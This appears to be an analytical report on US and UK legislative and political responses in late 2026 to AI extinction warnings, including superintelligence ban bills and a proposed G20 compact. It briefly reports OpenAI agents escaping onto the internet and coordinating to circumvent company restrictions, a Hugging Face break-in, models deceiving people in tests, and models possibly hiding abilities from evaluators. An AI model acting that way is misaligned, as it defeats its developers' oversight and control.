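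A deeper objection is that ControlAI has misunderstood why governments fail to act. A critic commenting on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, another version of the ControlAI leaders' plan, described the dispute as "mistake vs conflict theory." Under mistake theory, politics goes wrong because people lack information, so honest briefings can fix it. Under conflict theory, it goes wrong because powerful people want different things, and information alone changes little. ControlAI's leaders reply that nobody gains from extinction, so their cause should face less opposition than most. But a company or a minister can agree that extinction would be terrible and still think it unlikely, or expect a rival to build superintelligence anyway. Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047 even though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

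## September 2026: Congress reacts to a researcher's warning and passes nothing

By the end of summer 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills on testing frontier models or shutting them down, but none was close to a vote. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a more drastic bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

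Sanders built his case on that summer's incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, says more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It quotes some of the messages, including "We should obey collective." Language models easily produce dramatic prose, so these lines are weak evidence of the agents' goals. It is more worrying that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's staff also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if a model became too capable for their safeguards. The bill would replace those promises with a legal duty.

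### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had spent the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his shares in the company. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." The Straits Times reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves.

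Several people still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years," according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

The companies' leaders responded within days. On September 9 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to advance its models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

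Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a federal regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation. Josh Hawley told Altman that a Senate subcommittee he leads was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, and Richard Blumenthal sent Altman his own questions. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing with experts, which he held the following week.

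### Why this warning traveled further

Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it included lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules, as did Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona, two possible presidential candidates in 2028.

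Coxon's message was not new. In July more than 1,000 scientists at the leading companies had warned of "a real risk" that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to a Sanders post that appears in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were also far more eminent than Coxon, so the speaker's authority cannot explain the difference.

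Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, gave the Wall Street Journal another explanation: most politicians had never heard from a researcher before (republished by Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). Only five senators had attended the July 2023 hearing with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Coxon's post reached members on their phones. The post was also short and gave a date within the careers of most of its readers.

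Giving up his shares probably made Coxon more credible, since nobody could accuse him of talking up a product to attract investors. His colleagues' support mattered too. A company can usually portray one departing critic as an outlier, but Anthropic could not easily do that when the head of its alignment science had publicly called Coxon "correct."

The warning also came at an unusually good time. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks earlier, so members who might once have dismissed the warning as science fiction had a recent example of models escaping control. The midterm elections were eight weeks away, and politicians with national ambitions were competing to publish plans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released one the same month that Gavin Newsom ordered California's officials to speed up the state's new audit laws. No survey of members shows which of these causes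 mattered most. The incidents and the resignation seem to have caused the reaction together, since neither the July break-in nor the July letter had set off such a reaction by itself.

### Members who doubted the warning

The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The member said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility, but that Congress did need to understand AI better. The comment supports an older fear among AI policy specialists that talking about extinction makes campaigners sound like cranks. It also suggests that public statements that week overstated the agreement among Democrats, because members who disagreed had little reason to say so under their own names.

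Others questioned Coxon's motives. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes and warn about AI. Some of those groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism." Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz seems to have had mixed views, since he also said on television that week, "This is scary stuff."

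President Trump went further on September 14, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them. Critics usually complain that companies ask for regulation because they expect to profit from it, as Hawley and others suspected in 2023, whereas Trump said this regulation could bankrupt them.

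Coxon had claimed that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone, and that they are right. The skeptics mostly ran these two claims together. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they held the belief themselves, and any coordination with nonprofits would not make that untrue. But neither a resignation nor a colleague's endorsement can establish that the belief is correct, and Hubinger himself judged current models to be low-risk. Nothing that happened that week contradicted the anonymous Democrat's skepticism about the second claim. Still, if the staff's belief was sincere, Congress had a reason to find out what they had seen, and a charge of political activism did not remove that reason.

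### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, the same week as Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the bill would cover considerably smaller models. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

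Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor models throughout their life. The department could order a company to change or disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

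This resembles the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, but a moratorium would come first. Because the pause would end with an event instead of on a set date, a president who wanted AI development to resume quickly would have a reason to staff the department with AI enthusiasts and publish permissive rules. The pause would last longer if the president neglected the department or the Senate refused to confirm its secretary.

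Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), prison terms could apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unconnected to a company, who violate the law recklessly. That wording suggests an ordinary engineer carrying out a company's plans would not face prison. A company could lose its authorization and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

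Finally, the United States would have to seek a worldwide ban. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity," according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and did not want anyone to gamble on it.

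Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach." Even the less sweeping AI bills had little chance of passing the Republican Congress, and in November both versions of this bill were still in committee.

### Could anyone apply the definition?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to reach that level. This was close to a definition of artificial general intelligence, which Brockman thought Astra might be. Under it, a court could have found that the bill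 permanently banned Astra, which OpenAI had just put on sale.

The sponsors' September 23 release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly. The term covers an AI that either "exceeds" human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

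To apply the first test to Astra, officials would have to decide which humans to compare it with. If it outperformed the average adult in 13 of 20 domains, a typical professional in eight and the world's best specialist in two, it would be illegal only when compared with the average adult. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Listing programming once, or splitting it into debugging, design and testing, could change the result for the same model. And they would have to decide whether a model exceeds human performance if it writes contracts no better than a lawyer but does so in seconds.

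The definition would carry a criminal penalty, and American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A regulator could clarify the definition by publishing a list of tests and a passing score, though any legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The recklessness requirement also gives developers some protection, because a company that tested carefully and misjudged a borderline model would have a good defense.

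The second test avoids the problem of comparison but is harder to carry out. Evaluators cannot let a system try to overthrow a government, so they would have to look for the necessary skills, such as hacking, deception and copying itself to other computers, and then judge whether these added up to a real danger. The answer would depend partly on how well people had defended their networks and how much access they had given the system. A model might also pass by hiding its abilities from evaluators, which is one of the most dangerous skills.

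A more basic difficulty is that the ban applies to building superintelligence, but a developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it. The pause would therefore rely heavily on the compute threshold. Sanders and Casar combine the two kinds of threshold, compute and capability, that Altman compared for senators in 2023.

The bill also has a third trigger, which has attracted less attention. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," Roll Call reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

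This list could clearly cover models already in use, unlike the definition of superintelligence. Some had already deceived people in laboratory tests, and several companies could not rule out that their models would help with a biological weapon. If the government enforced the list literally, it might have to ban most of the leading models. The sponsors seem to expect something milder, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But developers have no dependable way to remove a general ability such as deception, which draws on the same understanding of people that makes a model useful. The effect on existing models would therefore depend largely on how strictly the department interpreted a few words about precursors.

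### Four days in session

Congress returned from recess on September 14, and the House had only four working days before it left for six weeks to campaign for the November 3 elections. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that a group of House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until Congress passed AI safeguards. ExecutiveGov reported that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up the AI bills already before them.

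Johnson opposed regulating AI in an emergency session, telling CNN on September 13 that if Congress tried, "we will lose the race to China." Two days later he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies that wanted to slow down should do so: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He used some of the House's remaining time for a bill about data centers.

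His advice to the companies overlooks why it is hard for them to slow down. Amodei had asked the whole industry to do so. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals without making the world much safer, and even if it trusts its rivals' promises, it cannot check whether they are keeping them. A law that applied to all of them would solve that problem, at least within the United States. However, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and others publicly welcomed sensible rules but had at times privately warned against measures they considered too burdensome.

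Trump had previously said he favored kill switches. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports his claim about the government's power, but the government chose when to use that power and told Congress little.

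At the United Nations on September 22, Trump said the United States would "only encourage superintelligence." He may have meant AI in general, because he also announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," saying that "artificial" sounded fake. But in the same speech he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, so he would almost certainly have opposed the Sanders–Casar bill.

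The president preferred to deal with the companies directly. Johnson said on September 15 that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, and that month Trump reached a voluntary accord with company heads. A company could abandon the accord without breaking any law, as with the commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023. The accord let Republicans say the president was acting, which gave them another reason not to legislate. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reported that in November the administration still relied on voluntary commitments rather than binding safety rules.

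### The stalled talks in the Senate

The most promising negotiation in September involved Ted Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz could schedule a markup and Thune could give the bill time on the Senate floor, two of the stages where earlier bills had died.

Their bill would address catastrophic risks, such as nuclear or biological threats that AI makes easier. Developers would have to work with government experts to test their models and verify that they were safe. The bill builds on one by Thune and Klobuchar that a committee approved in the previous Congress. The senators had not published a text, and Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while."

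Thune said on September 15 that he thought the bill took the right approach but was unsure whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch, a week after Coxon's post.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Her absence mattered because any bill would need about seven Democratic votes to end a filibuster, and other Democrats were likely to listen to her. Democrats also had reason to look closely at any preemption proposal from Cruz because he had taken part in the 2025 moratorium campaign.

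On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck," the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. He said he was frustrated.

Meanwhile Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced systems. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's networks. The bill was finished, had sponsors from both parties, and would let companies keep developing models. But it sat in Cruz's committee, and he and Thune were working on a different bill. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing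 informally and that he wanted to "firm it up," but senators who were content with informal testing had little reason to hurry.

Many Democrats were also prepared to wait. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the party in the House, called for "decisive congressional action immediately," but his party could not bring a bill to the floor without Johnson. Members talked instead about acting in 2027, when they hoped to control one or both chambers. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. NPR reported, in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier proposals.

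Democrats had a clear political reason to wait, because they expected to gain seats and a compromise in September would have had to satisfy Cruz and Trump. But the president could still veto a bill if they won a majority, so waiting until 2027 could improve the bill's text without making it more likely to become law.

Solender observed that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines during crises. After the January 6 attack and the pandemic, it passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, computer chips and guns, all with President Biden's support. In September 2026, however, the president was telling his party that the crisis was a hoax. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, publicly rejected that word, but he was retiring. Even he wanted the industry to regulate itself first and Congress to write some of the industry's rules into law afterward.

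### The race with China

Johnson's main argument against a moratorium was that the United States would "lose our edge to China." Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that his country was ahead "by a lot." Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that the Chinese government considers AI an existential race and invests accordingly, while Americans treat it less seriously.

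The argument assumes that leading in AI gives a country a decisive advantage and that China is close enough to take the lead. It also assumes that China is unwilling to restrain itself and that the proposed American rules would slow development enough to matter.

Opponents disputed most of these arguments. Being first is no advantage if the winner loses control of the system, a danger Mark Beall described to the House China committee in 2025. Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens his case, because a country that is far ahead can delay somewhat and still be ahead. He could reply that the lead is worth keeping and that an open-ended pause might erase it.

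The last assumption is the weakest when applied to most of the bills before Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing while development continued, and the kill switch bill would interrupt a company only after a serious incident. California's SB 53 had been in force since January and had not prevented OpenAI from releasing Astra. Johnson and other critics tended to respond as though a moratorium, which few members supported, were the only proposal.

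The argument does have force against the Sanders–Casar bill, because the pause would begin at once in the United States, whether or not China agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own safety limits according to its appetite for risk. That is a good reply to Johnson's faith in self-regulation, but it leaves open what China would do.

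On China, Sanders said Ronald Reagan was "smart enough" to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiate a nuclear treaty. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, also called for an urgent dialogue with China on guardrails and testing, and Khanna wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards." Before Coxon's resignation, Steinhauser had called on Trump and Xi to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

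Trump wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But AI safety was expected to be a central subject of their talks that week. An agreement would be difficult to verify because inspectors can count missiles and watch factories, but the software that makes an AI system dangerous can be copied and hidden. The large data centers that train the most capable models are easier to find, which is one reason campaigners want to track advanced chips.

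The Cold War comparison also counts against the part of the bill that would stop advanced AI development before negotiations begin. Reagan's 1987 treaty with Gorbachev eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, but the United States had first deployed its own in Europe and could offer to remove them. A country that had already stopped building advanced AI would have less to offer, though Sanders could argue that its lead and its control over advanced chip exports would be enough to get China to negotiate.

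## September to December 2026: Parliament's bill to ban superintelligence and the government's answer

On September 8, 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Labour MP Alex Sobel used a ten-minute speech to introduce a bill that would make it a crime to build superintelligence in Britain (UK Parliament, 2026). Sobel had tabled NC12, the shutdown clause that MPs debated in June, but this time he proposed a whole new law.

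Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control." According to Pinsent Masons, he compared such a system to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres." ControlAI had drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

### What the bill would forbid

The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, counts a system as superintelligence if it can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Unlike the American ban bill, this definition doesn't require deciding which humans to compare a model with. Under both bills, though, someone has to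 judge what a model could do without letting it try.

The definition may be wider than its drafters intended, because it does not require the system to act on its own. It could arguably cover a hacking model that let criminals paralyze several ministries at once, though few people would call that model superintelligent. A court might read "serious damage" strictly, but a developer facing life imprisonment would want more certainty.

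An individual who develops, deploys or operates such a system could be sentenced to up to life in prison. Developing one intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk would be a crime, as would facilitating its development. Someone charged with intentional development could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defense. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A developer with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined up to £200 million, plus up to about £274,000 for each further day the offense continued. The court would also have to order the model forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

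Ordinary engineers could be liable too. Anyone who takes part in a company's offense would count as having committed it, unless they can show that they didn't intend it, couldn't reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing. The bill promises protection to people who report accidents or other people's offenses, but the reporting schemes might not be ready in time. The crimes would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the schemes.

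### The precursors

Most of the bill deals with what would come before superintelligence. The draft calls these things "precursors" and treats three kinds differently.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers record who buys it, how much and for what purpose; every supplier reports suspected offenses |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, with little or no human direction | Developers take precautions, set by the Home Secretary, to avoid material improvements |
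| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Banned, with the same penalties as building superintelligence |

Unlike most of the bills in Congress, the draft sets no compute threshold. Its rules on skills would probably restrict today's companies more than the ban itself. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for the listed skills, and manage other abilities that might transfer to those skills, such as programming. A model that writes better software also tends to be better at breaking into it. If a new model improved materially at one of the listed skills, a court would presume that its developer had run a substantial risk. The developer could defend itself by showing that it had weighed that risk properly and taken the prescribed precautions.

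ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat. He says the campaign is not aimed at AI in general, but a strict Home Secretary could use these rules to stop almost any improvement in general-purpose models in Britain. The draft does require the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions went no further than necessary. How narrow the bill turned out to be would depend largely on regulations that have not been written.

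The ban on automated research has the opposite weakness. It would apply only if an AI system determined or influenced the goals or methods of the work and no person had approved them before each important stage. In its provisions on skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory," but it has no such wording for research, so a company might comply by having an employee approve whatever its agents proposed.

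Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without letting staff watch or keep a copy of the tests, so the company could not train a model to pass them. If one of the listed skills reached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and could renew the order. This power would cover models under development, which NC12 did not.

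### Reach and prospects

The bill applies only to work done in the United Kingdom, including work in which a substantial part of the technical or organizational steps takes place there. It would cover much of what Google DeepMind does in London, but not a model that an American company built entirely in the United States. A company could avoid the ban by moving the work abroad.

The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections to check compliance and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting on the ban every six months and report to Parliament each year. A court could perhaps establish whether ministers had held the meetings, but it could hardly order them to secure a worldwide ban.

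Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. Bills introduced by ten-minute speech very rarely succeed, and one that creates inspectors would probably also need the government to propose the spending. Members often propose such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Commons set the second reading for November 13, a Friday. On the day Sobel spoke, the government had already said it would not support the bill, although it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

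### Seventy names and a refusal

On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, build a "coalition of the willing" and pursue an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, former civil service head Robin Butler, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

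The September letter is better evidence of support for a ban than anything ControlAI had collected before, because it asks for a ban and the group's campaign statement does not mention one. Miotti presents the letter as a response to Coxon's warning three days earlier, but ControlAI would have struggled to find 70 willing parliamentarians in that time if it had not spent two years briefing them. The signatories were still only about one in twenty of the people entitled to sit in Parliament.

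Other politicians wanted international action without Sobel's bill. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and said he did not mean a ban on innovation. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, proposed a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI, with an agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites.

Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. At Prime Minister's Questions on September 9, Davey asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release the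 previous week, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. If the Financial Times was right, the institute still needed each company's consent to test its models, which a Commons committee had complained about in 2024.

President Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations on September 22. A few hours later, Burnham offered Britain there as an "honest broker" that would work toward a single set of global principles for frontier AI. He had said beforehand that he was seeking a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he wanted to assure Trump of this.

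Burnham did not sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and compulsory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and Canada, but not the United States or China. Jones suggested that ministers wanted to stay in step with Washington, partly because the institute has special access to American models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He thought Britain could sign anyway and then help negotiate terms with the Americans.

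### The cyber security bill as a vehicle

While Sobel's bill waited, peers used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then moving through the Lords, to raise AI. Some revived the idea behind NC12 by proposing last-resort powers to shut down data centers or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true, but the power was meant for an emergency in a British data center, where it could be useful even if it had no effect abroad. Kelly (2026) reports a stronger objection from critics in the industry, that a switch "only solves half the problem" while British firms rely on foreign technology.

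Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, something Labour had supported in opposition. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, because he thought the bill left too much of the economy uncovered. The government rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

On October 19, ministers tabled their own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that it was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described a much broader measure. If an energy company or data center used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a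 critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalize it if it refused.

Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, with very little time for debate. She also argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that rules can delay their release. She cited research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The British delays came before the country had any law on frontier models, so the 7% figure does not measure how much delay a testing law would add. The higher EU figure is consistent with regulation having some effect.

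If Smith's reading is right, the clause would give Britain its first legal power to make a frontier developer test a model, which would partly fulfil Labour's 2024 manifesto promise. But it would probably be of little use against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because it is part of a cyber security bill. According to UK Parliament, the Lords considered amendments on October 26 and the Commons took up the Lords' changes on November 24, with the bill due back in the Lords on December 7.

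### Whistleblowers and companies before MPs

On October 8, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules in a wider law should go and which risks they should address.

Five days later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and last heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Members had planned to ask whether the law should require independent tests before release and reports of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems and loss of human control.

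The committee's chair, Labour MP Liam Byrne, said it had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed. He also said officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act." Both remarks come from the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (UK Parliament, 2026). A chair launching an inquiry has reason to make the problem sound urgent, but his account of the officials' position agrees with what Breese had found. The long-term inquiry has no closing date. The committee plans to publish short reports timed to government decisions and to check later whether ministers and companies have kept their commitments.

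### Burnham's evidence on November 30

On November 30 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the prime minister a few times a year, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point," and read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it. It wrote that companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months." According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

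The first of these statements is a forecast, which the institute hedged heavily. The last describes the present state of the evidence, so it would hold even if progress slowed. The institute tests frontier models and has no product to sell, so it is harder to dismiss than a company or a campaigner. In February 2024 a Lords committee had told ministers not to let talk of existential catastrophe distract them from nearer risks. By November 2026 the government's own testers were warning the prime minister about control of the technology.

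Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, saying its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he gave no breakdown, so part of the increase may reflect victims paying more attention to AI.

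His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact," which he hopes the G20 will agree at its summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
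- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he offered the institute's help to other countries. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is well placed to help because its institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026).

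The first guardrail would demand the most and comes closest to Sobel's bill. If people must always be able to control AI, developers should not build much more capable systems until someone has reliable evidence that people could control them. Burnham's published principles do not state that conclusion or explain what a developer should do if it cannot meet the first guardrail. A government could sign the compact believing that its companies already complied.

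### International principles before a British law

Burnham indicated that a dedicated AI bill should wait for international principles, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a good case for waiting if the bill is a ban. Most frontier development happens abroad, so a British ban would mainly move work out of London, and a rogue system built in California would be just as dangerous to people in Leeds. Britain also relies on access to American companies' models. An early British law could annoy the Trump administration, whose consent any G20 agreement needs, and might have to be rewritten once other countries settle their standards.

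The case is much weaker for the second and third guardrails. Britain could require incident reports and independent checks now, as a condition of selling a model in the country. California already requires incident reports, and companies continue to operate there. If other governments later agreed on a different standard, Parliament could amend the law. Ministers seem to accept part of this reasoning, because their clause in the cyber security bill would apply to foreign developers before any compact exists.

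Waiting also weakens Britain's position with the companies. In September officials told them that Britain expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate to get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Companies have less reason to fear that threat if the prime minister has said that the main law will come later. Miotti and Sobel want Britain to ban superintelligence at home while it seeks agreement abroad. In an article about the G20 presidency, Sobel argued that the longer international talks are delayed, the greater the danger of losing control. Labour's 2008 climate law offers some support for acting first, since it bound Britain seven years before the Paris agreement. But a unilateral ban on superintelligence would be harder on Britain than a carbon target was, because the banned work could move abroad almost at once.

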